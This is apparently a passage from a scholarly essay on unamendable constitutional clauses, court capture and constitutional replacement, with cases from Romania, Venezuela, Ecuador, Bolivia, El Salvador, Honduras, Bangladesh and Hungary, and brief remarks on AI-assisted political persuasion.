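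In a 2015 case about a referendum on children's rights, the Supreme Court explained that a challenger must show it is reasonably possible that the wrongdoing changed the result, which is easier than proving that it did. But the 1995 case suggests how hard an AI campaign would be to challenge. The breach was admitted and the margin was only about half a percentage point, yet nobody could say how many votes the money had changed. The only remedy that worked was the order to stop the spending, made before the vote.

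### Romania annuls an election over online manipulation

Romania's Constitutional Court went much further in December 2024, though in a presidential election rather than a referendum. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly came first in the opening round on 24 November. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu v. Romania* gives his share as 22.94%, more than two million votes. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December after a recount. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence files about the campaign.

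On 6 December the court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative. Bianca Selejan-Gutan points out in *The Second Round that Wasn't* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that voting in the second round had already begun.

*Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's grounds for the annulment. The court found that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage from opaque social media algorithms and AI, that his campaign material lacked the labels required by law, and that he had declared zero spending. But the intelligence files reported that a single account had paid influencers $381,000 to promote him, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*.

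The evidence about money and missing labels was the strongest part of the case. Claims about Russia were weaker, at least at first. In May 2025, *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) stated that nobody had yet proved Russian influence. Four months later, Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reported the prosecutor general's view that Russia had run a large campaign of bots and trolls. President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeated election, said in November 2026 that the annulment had not rested directly on Russian interference, according to Agerpres' *Nicușor Dan* (2026). The court named AI as a cause, but the conduct in Dobrescu's summary is mostly hidden payment and promotion by algorithms, so the case is poor evidence of what persuasive chatbots can do.

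It is harder to say whether the manipulation changed the result. Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*, quotes the presidency's argument that a candidate who polled at 3% two weeks earlier could not have reached 23% without it. The jump shows that pollsters missed something, but that could have been unlawful promotion, lawful persuasion, or voters hiding their intentions. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so unlawful promotion put him in the run-off only if it won him roughly that many votes. But second and third place were under 3,000 votes apart, so even a small distortion could have decided who faced him.

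The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set standards for such cases without judging the Romanian ruling itself. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) says that irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, but that requiring proof that they changed it would ask too much. The Commission thinks breaches of the rules on money and transparency can justify annulment, but a candidate's messages hardly ever can, because of freedom of political speech. It also says courts should hear the affected candidates, act without a complaint only in exceptional circumstances that the law clearly regulates, and not rely on classified intelligence alone.

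The Romanian court had some basis for its ruling under these standards, since it cited breaches of the rules on advertising and finance. Its procedure was much weaker. It did not act on a formal complaint, left the complaints that had been filed unanswered, and decided within two days of the declassification. The presidency later conceded that the evidence was incomplete because there was no time to verify it thoroughly, though it says later checks confirmed the court's findings.

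Romanian lawyers still disagree about the ruling two years later. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, called it a black stain on the court's history (Novacovici and Hera, 2026, *Fost președinte CCR*). The court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, said the ruling had alerted the world to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*).

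A government that manipulated its own referendum would probably be safer from such a ruling than Georgescu was. The Romanian court relied on files that the intelligence services compiled and the president chose to publish. Those services would be less likely to investigate their own government, and a president would have no reason to declassify the results. The power to annul a vote could also help a leader who lost one, since a friendly court might annul the result over the opposition's use of AI. The Venice Commission's requirements of a hearing and public evidence would make that abuse harder.

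### Venezuela's constituent assembly of 1999

Chávez won the presidency in December 1998 after promising a new constitution. The 1961 constitution, then in force, let Congress start an amendment or a general reform but did not mention a constituent assembly. Chávez's opponents held most of the seats in Congress.

The Supreme Court opened another route on 19 January 1999. An ordinary statute allowed referendums on matters of national importance, and the court held that one could ask voters whether to call an assembly. It described the people's constituent power as prior and superior to the existing legal order. The judges did not clearly say whether Congress had to amend the constitution first, and Chávez took the ruling as permission to proceed without an amendment. He signed the decree for the referendum on 2 February, the day he took office.

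Voters approved the assembly in April by a large majority, with turnout under 40%. They also approved the electoral rule Chávez had proposed. Under this rule, voters in each state could choose as many individual candidates as there were seats, and the candidates with the most votes won.

Under this rule, a disciplined majority can win far more than its share of the seats. Suppose a state has five seats and 60% of its voters support the president. If they all vote for the same five candidates, each of the five gets 60% of the vote, no opponent gets more than 40%, and the president's side takes every seat. A proportional rule would have given it three. Chávez's movement handed out cards telling supporters which names to choose, while the opposition split its votes among many candidates. By Landau's account, the movement won more than 90% of the seats with between half and two-thirds of the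 votes.

Venezuela's Supreme Court ruled in April 1999 that the constituent assembly would be bound by the 1961 constitution until a new one took effect. When the assembly met in August, it declared that it held original constituent power and gave itself authority over all other institutions. It created by decree a commission that could dismiss judges, and it restricted Congress to a few functions. A majority of the Supreme Court accepted the decree on judges. The court's president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned, saying that the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered.

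The assembly wrote the constitution in about two months, and voters approved it on 15 December. A week later, the assembly abolished Congress and the Supreme Court and appointed new judges, a prosecutor and an electoral council under a "transitional regime" that was not in the text voters had approved. The new supreme court, whose judges the assembly had appointed under that regime, nevertheless upheld it.

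An unamendable clause would have stopped none of this, because Chávez never used the amendment procedure. The Supreme Court made its most important mistake in January, when it accepted that the people could act outside the constitution but did not settle who would write the rules for them. By August it was trying to enforce a limit on a body whose authority it had described as superior to the law.

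### Assemblies in Ecuador and Bolivia

Rafael Correa followed a similar plan in Ecuador, where his movement had not run candidates for Congress in 2006. In March 2007, legislators tried to remove the head of the electoral tribunal in a dispute over the planned referendum, and the tribunal dismissed 57 of the 100 legislators. On 15 April about 82% of voters approved an assembly. The following week the Constitutional Tribunal ordered most of the dismissed legislators reinstated, and Congress, now with replacement members, responded by dismissing the Constitutional Tribunal's judges. When the assembly met in November, it put Congress into recess and made laws itself.

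Bolivia's assembly started from different rules. President Evo Morales took office in January 2006, but opposition parties controlled the Senate, so the law calling the assembly was a compromise. It created 255 seats. In each of 70 districts, the leading list took two seats and the runner-up took one. In each of the nine departments, the leading list took two of five further seats. The most any party could win was therefore

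70 × 2 + 9 × 2 = 158 seats,

or 62% of the total. The new text needed two-thirds, which is 170 seats, so even a landslide could not have let one party write the constitution alone.

| Assembly | Seats | President's party or supporters: share of votes | President's party or supporters: share of seats | What happened to the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 1999 | 131 | Between half and two-thirds | Over 90% | The assembly restricted it, then abolished it |
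| Ecuador, 2007 | 130 | About 70% | 62% (80 seats) | The assembly put it into recess |
| Bolivia, 2006 | 255 | About 51% | 54% (137 seats) | It kept working and renegotiated the text |

Morales's party tried to get around the two-thirds rule. Members spent months arguing over whether it applied to every vote, and protesters died in clashes in Sucre. In December 2007 the assembly approved a draft with the votes of two-thirds of the members present, while most of the opposition was absent. But Congress still had to call the referendum, and the government needed opposition votes there. In October 2008 the parties agreed to change more than a hundred articles, and Morales promised to seek only one more term. Voters approved the revised text in January 2009.

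Bolivia's process was violent and broke some of its own rules, but the opposition won real concessions. The electoral rule explains part of the difference from Venezuela. The survival of Congress probably explains more, since the final bargain was made there. Morales was also weaker than Chávez in several regions, which would have mattered under any electoral rule.

### Ecuador's vote of November 2025

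Correa's 2008 constitution sets out how it can be replaced. Landau explains that the president, two-thirds of the legislature or 12% of voters can start the process, but a majority of voters must approve the assembly in a referendum. The text sets no explicit limits on what an elected assembly may do. Voters must then approve the new constitution in a second referendum.

President Daniel Noboa of Ecuador tried to convene a constituent assembly in 2025. In August he led a march against the Constitutional Court, which had suspended parts of his security laws. In September he issued a decree calling a vote on an assembly and sent it to the electoral authority without the court's prior review. The court suspended the decree. Noboa then submitted the question to the court, which allowed it.

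On 16 November more than 61% of voters said No, seven months after Noboa had won re-election with about 56%. They also rejected his proposal to allow foreign military bases. A popular president can therefore lose a referendum even soon after winning an election. Noboa would have needed more than 11 extra percentage points to win, so the two points that the most favourable AI campaigns add in the earlier illustrations would not have changed the result, though they could have decided Ireland's divorce referendum.

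The prior review mattered mainly because it made Noboa follow the procedure; the court let the question itself through. Voters then knew that they would get to vote on the assembly's text. They refused to call an assembly, so nobody learned whether one loyal to Noboa would have interfered with the court while drafting.

### Rules for replacing a constitution

Landau and Dixon argue in *Constraining Constitutional Change* that it makes little sense to restrict amendment but leave replacement free. A leader can abuse either, and a total replacement may be more dangerous because it can change the courts, the electoral rules and the president's powers at once. Limits on amendment alone may even encourage leaders to choose replacement. Kenya's lower courts had tried to close this gap with their four steps, which the Supreme Court later rejected.

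One safeguard is to place interim limits on the assembly until the new constitution takes effect. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 contained 34 principles that the final text had to respect, including the separation of powers, and it required a new Constitutional Court to check that it did. In September 1996 the court refused to certify the first draft. The assembly revised it, and the court approved the new version that December. Chile's rules for its 2021 convention similarly barred members from claiming sovereignty or taking over the work of other institutions. The convention complied, and voters rejected its draft in 2022.

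Another safeguard is to elect the assembly by proportional representation, often with a two-thirds rule for approving the text. Colombia used proportional representation in 1990, after its Supreme Court had described the constituent power as unlimited. The Liberals, the largest party, won only 25 of the 70 elected seats and had to bargain with former guerrillas and conservatives. Judges in Colombia and Venezuela had accepted much the same theory of the people's power, so the theory alone cannot explain why Colombia's assembly spread power while Venezuela's concentrated it.

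Electing the assembly proportionally would also reduce what a leader could gain by using AI to persuade voters. In a proportional assembly of 130, two extra points of the vote would add roughly three seats. Under Venezuela's rule, a leader's side could win all five seats in a five-seat state by moving from 49.5% to 50.5% of the vote. This is an inference from the arithmetic and the persuasion experiments, and no assembly election has tested it.

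These safeguards have worked mainly where no leader dominated. Nelson Mandela's party held 63% of the seats in South Africa's assembly, just short of two-thirds, and no party controlled Chile's convention. A movement with 70% of the vote, like Correa's in 2007, can clear a two-thirds rule even under a perfectly proportional system. It can also declare, as Venezuela's assembly did, that a body holding original power need not obey limits from the old constitution. Judges can answer that voters approved the assembly together with its limits, although the assembly may be about to dismiss those judges. Their argument is stronger if the limits were printed in the ballot question.

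Strict rules on replacement can also leave citizens stuck with a bad constitution. Chile's 1980 constitution came from a military dictatorship, and its critics spent decades trying to replace it. Limits on how an assembly is elected and what it may do while it sits avoid most of this problem, because the assembly can still write almost any constitution that a broad majority of its members will accept.

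## Captured courts and clauses that serve the incumbent

Limits on amendment restrain leaders only while someone else controls those limits. A government that picks the judges can decide how they apply the basic-structure doctrine. Lawyers call this court capture. A governing party can also write entrenched rules that protect its own laws and officials from the next government. This tactic, called lock-in, also obstructs voters who later want a change.

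### How governments capture courts

Packing a court means adding seats and filling them with allies, as Hungary did after 2010. A government can also dismiss judges before their terms end, force them out with a lower retirement age, or take away the court's jurisdiction over the cases that matter.

Suppose a court has nine judges, three of whom side with the government. To win a majority by packing the court, the government must add four seats, which gives it seven votes out of 13. Replacing sitting judges takes only two appointments, which give it five votes out of nine. Stripping the court's jurisdiction requires no appointments, but it leaves a hostile court in place that may annul the law stripping its jurisdiction.

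A government can use a seemingly neutral retirement age to choose which judges leave, because it knows every judge's date of birth. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), Fidesz lowered the age for all judges to 62 in 2011, forcing out senior judges, and the EU's Court of Justice found this unlawful the next year. In 2013 the government lifted the age limit so that five constitutional judges it favoured could stay. Farkas (2025), in *Hungary’s 14th Constitutional Amendment*, describes eligibility rules tailored in a similar way, which made it easier for government loyalists to join the judiciary.

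Under the second sentence of the imaginary amendment, the president appoints every judge, which would make all of this unnecessary. Most leaders have had to capture courts less directly.

### Abusive judicial review

A captured court can actively help a leader undermine democracy. In *Abusive Judicial Review*, Landau and Dixon (2020) apply the title phrase to rulings in which judges intentionally attack the democratic minimum core. In the weak form, judges uphold the government's attack on democracy and so make it look legitimate. In the strong form, judges carry out the attack themselves. For example, after the opposition won Venezuela's legislature in 2015, the Venezuelan Supreme Court nullified the legislature's powers in a series of decisions.

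Leaders use courts to remove term limits because people associate judicial review with democracy and the rule of law. A decree abolishing a term limit obviously benefits the president who issues it, but if a court finds that the limit violates human rights, foreign governments may hesitate to call the ruling an attack on democracy, and the leader can claim to be obeying the judges.

The definition depends on intent, so Tushnet's objection to judging motives applies too. Independent judges can rule in a president's favour in good faith, as Colombia's probably did in 2005. How the judges got their seats is better evidence of intent than anything in their opinions. A ruling deserves suspicion if the leader's allies have just removed the previous judges and the new ones then reverse settled law in the leader's favour.

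Abusive review particularly threatens unamendable clauses because a court can defeat such a clause without any amendment. The leader needs neither a referendum nor a supermajority for the change itself, and the clause stays in the text.

### El Salvador

El Salvador's constitution forbids any amendment to its rules on alternation in the presidency. In 2021 the country's judges let President Nayib Bukele seek a second consecutive term without any change to the text of those rules.

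Bukele's party won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly that February, exactly two-thirds, with about 66% of the vote. Unlike Hungary's majorities, this one closely matched the party's popular support. The new assembly met on 1 May, and that evening 64 members voted to dismiss all five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber, which had blocked some of Bukele's pandemic measures. They then dismissed the attorney general.

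The constitution let two-thirds of the assembly remove judges, but only for causes already specified in law. The assembly gave them no hearing. The judges declared their dismissal unconstitutional within hours, but the police escorted their replacements into the building the same night.

On 3 September the new judges ruled that Bukele could run again. The constitution barred anyone who had been president in the "immediately preceding" term. Lawyers had taken this to mean the term just before the one the candidate was seeking, so a president elected in 2019 could not stand in 2024. Earlier judges had held in 2014 that a departing president must wait ten years before running again. The new judges instead counted back from the term in progress at the election, which made the "preceding" term 2014–2019, when somebody else was president.

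Bukele won the 2024 election with more than 80% of the vote. The assembly first made the constitution easier to amend, then in 2025 abolished the limit on re-election. The ban on amending the alternation rules should have made that change void, but the judges who would have had to annul it owed their seats to Bukele's party.

El Salvador is a hard case for defenders of unamendability because its leader had popular support, and they want the clause to hold even against a leader whom most voters support. The two-thirds legislative majority could not lawfully change the term limit, but it could choose the judges who interpreted it. An unamendable clause therefore protects little unless choosing and removing judges is harder than amending the constitution, or at least requires the consent of other parties.

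### Honduras

The 1982 constitution of Honduras set one of the strictest term limits in the world. It allowed a president one term in a lifetime and barred any amendment to that rule. Officials who proposed changing it lost their posts immediately and could not hold office for ten years. Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019) note in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?* that the penal code also made promoting re-election punishable by five to ten years in prison. The dispute over the term limit helped bring down President Manuel Zelaya in 2009.

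In December 2012 the Honduran Congress dismissed four of the five judges on the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Congress, won the national presidency a year later. A former president and a group of legislators from Hernández's party then challenged the re-election ban. On 22 April 2015 the chamber, by then made up mostly of the 2012 replacements, held that the ban and the penalties protecting it did not apply. It reasoned that they violated freedom of expression and the right to take part in politics, including under the American Convention on Human Rights.

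As Landau and colleagues stress, these provisions were part of the original constitution, so the ruling went further than striking down an amendment. The judges acknowledged all provisions had the same rank, but said a court could apply one and not another to keep the text coherent. Germany's court raised that possibility in 1951 but has never acted on it.

Roznai's delegation theory cannot justify the Honduran ruling. The constitution-makers of 1982 were exercising the original power, and the Supreme Court is one of the bodies they created, so a judge who strikes out their work is not enforcing the limits of a delegation.

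The judges had a serious free-speech argument, since a democracy should not punish a citizen for suggesting a different term limit. But they could have removed the punishments and kept the limit, because a person can argue freely for a second term without being entitled to one. By disapplying both, they let Hernández run again in 2017. He won by less than two percentage points, in a count so irregular that the Organization of American States called for a new election.

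### The Central African Republic

The 2016 constitution of the Central African Republic limited presidents to two five-year terms and made the number and length of terms unamendable. The president's oath of office included a promise not to revise them. Faustin-Archange Touadéra took that oath twice. In August 2022, during his second term, he set up a committee by decree to write a new constitution.

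The Constitutional Court annulled the decrees on 23 September. Its president, Danièle Darlan, represented the country's law teachers on the court. The government retired her from her university post and then argued that she could no longer hold the seat, although the court's judges served fixed terms. A presidential decree removed her in October. The court, under its new president, let the project go ahead, and the new constitution won 95% of the vote in July 2023, according to official results. The constitution lengthened the presidential term to seven years and removed the two-term limit. Touadéra won a third term in December 2025.

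These judges applied the doctrine as intended, recognising that Touadéra was trying to replace the constitution to get around an unamendable clause. They ruled before the vote, as Colombia's judges had in 2010. Colombia's president accepted the ruling, but Touadéra found a way to remove the head of the court within about a month. Niger's president had acted more directly in 2009, dissolving a constitutional court that objected to a similar referendum. Fixed terms protect judges only if nobody can cut those terms short indirectly, for instance by ending the other job that qualifies a judge for the seat.

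### Pakistan's new constitutional court

A 1985 amendment to Pakistan's constitution bars courts from questioning constitutional amendments and declares that Parliament's amending power has no limits. Its wording is nearly the same as that of the clauses India's Supreme Court struck down in Minerva Mills. In 2015 a majority of Pakistan's Supreme Court nevertheless claimed the power to review amendments, though it upheld the ones before it.

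Pakistan's National Assembly passed the 27th Amendment on 12 November 2025 with 234 votes. The amendment moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The president appointed the new court's first chief justice on the prime minister's advice. The amendment also made it easier to transfer High Court judges against their will, and gave the president and the head of the army lifelong immunity from prosecution. Two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest the day after it passed.

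Separate constitutional courts are normal, and Germany has one. Under the minimum-core test, the problem is who chose the first judges and which cases they took over. Parliament did not need to dismiss any Supreme Court judges to make these changes. Anyone who wants to challenge the 27th Amendment must now go to the court it created, and to succeed they would have to persuade its judges that their own posts are unlawful.

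The majorities behind these four changes came from ordinary politics, without any known help from AI. A leader who did rely on AI would need a majority only briefly, at the right time, because the judges it appointed could long outlast the opinions that produced it. In the debater study, most of AI's effect on opinions faded within months, whereas a Supreme Court judge in El Salvador serves nine years. Although this argument is inferred from the persuasion experiments and the record of capture, it suggests that protecting judges' seats in the first weeks after an election matters more than it would if public opinion were stable.

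### Bangladesh's unamendable third

In Bangladesh the incumbent used an unamendable clause for its own ends. Sheikh Hasina's Awami League won 230 of 300 seats in December 2008 with just under half the vote. In June 2011 it used that majority to pass the 15th Amendment, which made the preamble, the first three parts of the constitution and other "basic" provisions unamendable. The three parts run from Article 1 to Article 47A, roughly a third of the document.

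Much of this was reasonable, since those parts contain the fundamental rights. But they also included a new article requiring public offices to display the portrait of Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the country's founding leader and Hasina's father, and no later parliament could lawfully have repealed that requirement. Another new article made it a grave crime to undermine citizens' confidence in the constitution.

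The same amendment abolished the non-party caretaker government that had supervised national elections since 1996. Bangladesh's parties had adopted that system because none trusted the others to run a fair vote. The Supreme Court had given the government grounds for abolishing it a few weeks earlier, when it held by four votes to three that rule by unelected caretakers violated democracy, which is part of the basic structure. The judges had said the next two elections could still use the system, but Parliament ended it immediately. The main opposition party then boycotted two of the next three elections.

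The 15th Amendment made many fundamental rights unamendable but removed the arrangement that made elections credible. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* warns that unamendable clauses tend to entrench a party's hold on power, especially in fragile democracies. They can be a bargaining tool for whoever controls the drafting, and the 2011 drafters faced almost no opposition in Parliament.

Hasina fled the country in August 2024 after a mass uprising. That December the High Court struck down the unamendable clause, the new crime and the abolition of the caretaker system, and restored a rule that voters must approve certain amendments. In November 2025 the Supreme Court's Appellate Division overturned its own 2011 ruling and revived the caretaker system for future elections. Judges had used the basic-structure doctrine to end the caretaker system and then to restore it, but they restored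 it only after Hasina had gone, much as India's court had grown bolder after Indira Gandhi's election defeat.

On 12 February 2026, under an interim government, Bangladeshis elected a new parliament and approved the July Charter, a package of constitutional reforms, in a referendum. Some of its proposals, such as new wording for the founding principles of the state, concern articles that the 2011 clause had made unamendable. If that clause had survived, opponents could have challenged the reforms as unconstitutional. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, long Hasina's main opponent, won more than two-thirds of the contested seats, so one party again largely holds the power to rewrite the constitution.

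### How Fidesz locked in its policies

Hungary's Fidesz government entrenched its policies by requiring a two-thirds vote of parliament to change them, without using an unamendable clause. Since the end of communism, Hungarian law had required that majority for statutes on a few basic subjects, such as elections and the courts, to make parties compromise. Fidesz renamed these statutes "cardinal laws" and extended the requirement to ordinary policy. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, counts about 35 areas covered by cardinal laws, from family policy to taxation.

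In *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the lawyer Beáta Bakó explains that the two-thirds rule was meant to make compromise necessary only for other parties. Fidesz could change these laws whenever it liked because it had two-thirds of the seats, but it expected that a successor with an ordinary majority could not.

Long terms for officials added to the effect, as did a Budget Council that could veto the state budget. The president could dissolve parliament if it had not adopted a budget by the end of March. Fidesz appointees on the council and a president chosen by Fidesz could in theory have forced a new government into an early election without winning a vote.

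The lock failed because Fidesz also kept electoral rules that reward the largest party. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won about 54% of the vote and 70% of the seats. Sadurski (2026) notes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that Fidesz had received almost the same shares in 2022. Allocating parliament's 199 seats in proportion to the vote would have given Tisza about 107, enough to govern but some 26 short of two-thirds. Magyar would then have been closer to the position of Poland's Donald Tusk, whose government had no supermajority and faced a hostile president, according to Social Europe.

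Any party that wins enough seats can at least meet a supermajority requirement. If Fidesz had copied Bangladesh and made its cardinal laws unamendable, Tisza could not have changed them lawfully, even with its 70%, without replacing the whole constitution.

### What Tisza has changed

On 15 June 2026, Hungary's new parliamentary majority passed the 16th Amendment, which limits prime ministers to eight years in office. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Constitution Always Speaks in the Present* (2026), the limit counts time served since 1990, so Orbán, who had served far longer than eight years, cannot hold the office again.

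The 17th Amendment was much broader. The government published it on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that parliament approved it on 13 July by 139 votes to six, while Fidesz boycotted the session. The table shows its main effects on the lock-in, drawing on Gizińska and on *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026).

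| Subject | Under Fidesz's rules | After the 17th Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal laws | About 35 areas need two-thirds | Fewer areas: tax, public finance, state assets and farmland sales need only a simple majority |
| State budget | The Budget Council can veto it | No veto |
| Constitutional Court judges | 12-year terms; parliament picks the court's president | Nine-year terms and retirement at 70; the judges pick their own president |
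| Constitutional Court jurisdiction | Restricted on tax and finance | Full |
| Heads of the supreme court and the courts' administration | Nine-year terms; wide choice for the head of state | Six-year terms; the head of state picks from up to three candidates whom judges recommend |

The amendment also ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. Magyar accused Sulyok of letting Orbán's government violate the rule of law. Under the existing constitution, parliament could have impeached the president, but Human Rights Watch points out that the Constitutional Court, which Fidesz had filled, would have conducted the process.

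Sulyok had tried to use the same court first, asking it in June to interpret the constitution. Daily News Hungary reported that seven of the 15 judges withdrew from the case, leaving eight when the law required ten. The court dropped the hearing. Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July. bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's president signs constitutional amendment ending his own mandate* summarises a video statement in which he warned that the change made the presidency depend on whichever majority governed.

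The new retirement age ended the terms of four constitutional judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt. Népszava's *Maga választhatná meg elnökét az Alkotmánybíróság, nem pedig az Országgyűlés* (2026) reports that parliament elected the lawyer Pál Sonnevend to the court on 27 July, and that Amnesty International criticised Tisza for using its two-thirds majority to fill the seat so quickly.

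### The dilemma over legal barriers

Anyone who condemned Fidesz for rewriting the constitution with a two-thirds vote now has to say whether Tisza may do the same. *Not Far Enough?* (Eijkelenberg, 2026) raises this problem for people who want stronger legal barriers, who have watched such barriers obstruct the repair of the courts in Poland and celebrated a majority large enough to bypass them in Hungary. If they excuse bypassing the barriers when they like the government, their respect for the barriers looks partisan.

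One reply is that Hungary is an exception. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026) defends the 17th Amendment as a temporary step towards a renewed constitutional order. But every government can call its situation exceptional, and Fidesz also claimed that a landslide had authorised a new beginning.

A better reply is to look at what each change does, as Petrov's test requires. Restoring the court's power over tax and budget laws and letting the judges choose their own president both give judges more control over Tisza itself. These changes differ in kind from Fidesz's, even though parliament passed them in the same way. The 12-year limit on serving in parliament, which counts past service, is much harder to defend. Gizińska calculates that it will bar 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from the next election, and Tisza, as a new party, will lose far fewer. Fazekas and colleagues at the Hungarian Helsinki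 Committee, a human rights group, call it the amendment's most problematic provision.

The change affecting judges is harder to assess. Parliament restored an age limit of 70, which the Hungarian Helsinki Committee considered acceptable because the same limit had applied until 2012. But the limit also let the governing party, acting alone, replace four of the judges who might review its next amendment. A court applying the rule suggested earlier, which treats that power as a warning sign, would have had grounds to object. Fazekas and colleagues would have ended the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had chosen without the opposition, and adopted new rules giving today's opposition a real part in choosing the successors. That seems sounder than what parliament did, because it would have removed more of Fidesz's appointees without letting Tisza alone choose their replacements.

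Defenders of entrenchment can consistently support removing barriers that protected one party, provided the new rules also bind the party that removes them, but they cannot consistently support letting a leader end the fixed terms of individual officials. Sulyok may have been a poor guardian of the constitution, but a later government with 70% of the seats could use the same one-sentence method to remove a good one.

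Eijkelenberg concludes more broadly that voters defeated the governing parties in Poland and Hungary and that courts and constitutional limits did much less, and both elections support this. But they provide little evidence of what an enforced unamendable clause could have done, because Hungary's Constitutional Court declined to apply such limits while it still could, and the Polish government never amended the constitution. Voters could also decide these elections only because the elections were still competitive enough for the governing parties to lose, and the democratic minimum core is supposed to protect that competitiveness.

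Hungary's next steps will show whether Tisza accepts limits on itself. Bakó recommends a more proportional electoral system, far fewer cardinal laws and a requirement that voters approve electoral laws in a referendum. If the electoral system stays the same, she would raise the majority needed to change the rules on the Constitutional Court to about four-fifths. According to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026), Tisza wants to make a constitutional majority harder to win, which would reduce its own chances of winning another.

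The government has also begun work on a new constitution. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) describes a bill for a 40-member drafting body with seats for the opposition, civil society groups and universities. The body would have no decision-making power, and the government would write the final text. Magyar has said that the process may take more than a year and that voters will decide on the result in a referendum (Bódog, 2026, *A Miniszterelnökség szerint tudják tartani az ígéretet*). The Venice Commission is due to adopt its opinion on Sulyok's removal and on questions about the new constitution at its session of 11–12 December (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*). Until parliament changes the rules, Tisza can adopt a constitution with only its own votes, and any party that wins about 54% of the vote at the next election could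 probably replace it in the same way.

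## Whether rigid clauses provoke coups and other breaks with the constitution

The argument that unamendable clauses protect a constitution holds only if a leader blocked by a court does not then succeed by force. Some critics think the clauses make force more likely. In August 2009, weeks after soldiers expelled the president of Honduras, the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg suggested in I-CONnect's *The Puzzle of Unamendable Provisions* that such clauses may indirectly encourage people to overturn the whole constitutional order. A change of government or constitution that openly breaches the existing constitution is called a constitutional rupture.

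1. Some leaders will not accept a limit on their power.
2. A limit with no lawful exit leaves these leaders only unlawful ones.
3. Absolute clauses therefore raise the chance of a rupture.

### What the argument has to prove

The first premise depends on how leaders behave when a limit starts to bind, and most of the evidence concerns presidential term limits. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues traced 234 presidents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half tried. But a president who tries to stay may still accept defeat. Malawi's president fell three votes short of an amendment to allow him another term in 2002, Nigeria's Senate blocked a similar amendment in 2006, and both presidents left office.

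The second premise is weaker. Versteeg and colleagues found no president since 2000 who simply ignored the constitution, although an earlier study had counted nine between 1870 and 1993. Presidents who could not amend a term limit wrote a new constitution, asked a court to reinterpret the limit, installed a successor they hoped to control, or delayed the election. Writing a new constitution worked every time, and going to court failed only once. An unamendable clause therefore usually leaves a president several ways to try to keep power that at least look lawful.

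These ways around a strict amendment rule can still do serious damage. Dixon and Landau's *Constitutional End Games* describes how Burundi's president, Pierre Nkurunziza, needed 80% of the legislature to change his term limit and fell one vote short. In 2015 his party went to the Constitutional Court instead, and the court let him run again. The court's vice-president refused to sign the ruling, fled to Rwanda and said that several judges had received death threats before changing their votes. Others contested this account. If it is true, the strict amendment rule moved the pressure from legislators to judges.

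If rigid clauses provoke coups and other breaks with the constitution, these should be more common under absolute clauses than under amendable ones when leaders are equally determined. Two cases cannot settle whether this is true, but in Honduras and Niger, the usual examples, the order of events gives some idea of what the clause contributed.

### Honduras in 2009

Article 374 of the Honduran constitution made the one-term limit unamendable, and Article 239 removed from office any official who proposed changing it. In ConstitutionNet's *Honduras*, David Landau, who advised the country's truth commission, calls Article 239 the "poison pill clause". Article 239 did not specify who would decide whether an official had violated it.

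President Manuel Zelaya, who took office in 2006, had allied with Hugo Chávez of Venezuela and wanted a constituent assembly to write a new constitution. The Law Library of Congress's *Constitutional Law Issues* describes what happened next.

| Date in 2009 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Zelaya orders a public consultation. It will ask whether the November general election should include a fourth ballot box, for a vote on calling an assembly. |
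| 8 May | The chief prosecutor asks an administrative court to annul the order. |
| 26 May | Zelaya replaces the consultation with an "opinion poll" on the same question, set for 28 June. |
| 27–29 May | The court suspends the consultation and anything else with the same purpose. Zelaya tells the army to help run the poll. |
| 16 June | An appeal court rejects Zelaya's appeal. |
| 26 June | The chief prosecutor accuses Zelaya of treason and other crimes, and a Supreme Court judge issues an arrest warrant. |
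| 28 June | Soldiers arrest Zelaya and fly him to Costa Rica. |

A few days before the poll, Zelaya's supporters had broken into a military base to get the ballots. The army had a warrant to arrest the president, but the constitution forbids exiling any Honduran. That afternoon Congress accepted a resignation letter that Zelaya denied writing. It then passed a decree removing him and replaced him with its own president, Roberto Micheletti.

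Foreign governments condemned the removal almost unanimously. Cassel (2009), in *Honduras*, reports that the Organization of American States (OAS) voted 33 to 0 against it and suspended Honduras. The United States stopped military and development aid but avoided the term "military coup", which would have required it to cut aid. The OAS readmitted Honduras in June 2011, after the government agreed to let Zelaya return, but he never regained the presidency.

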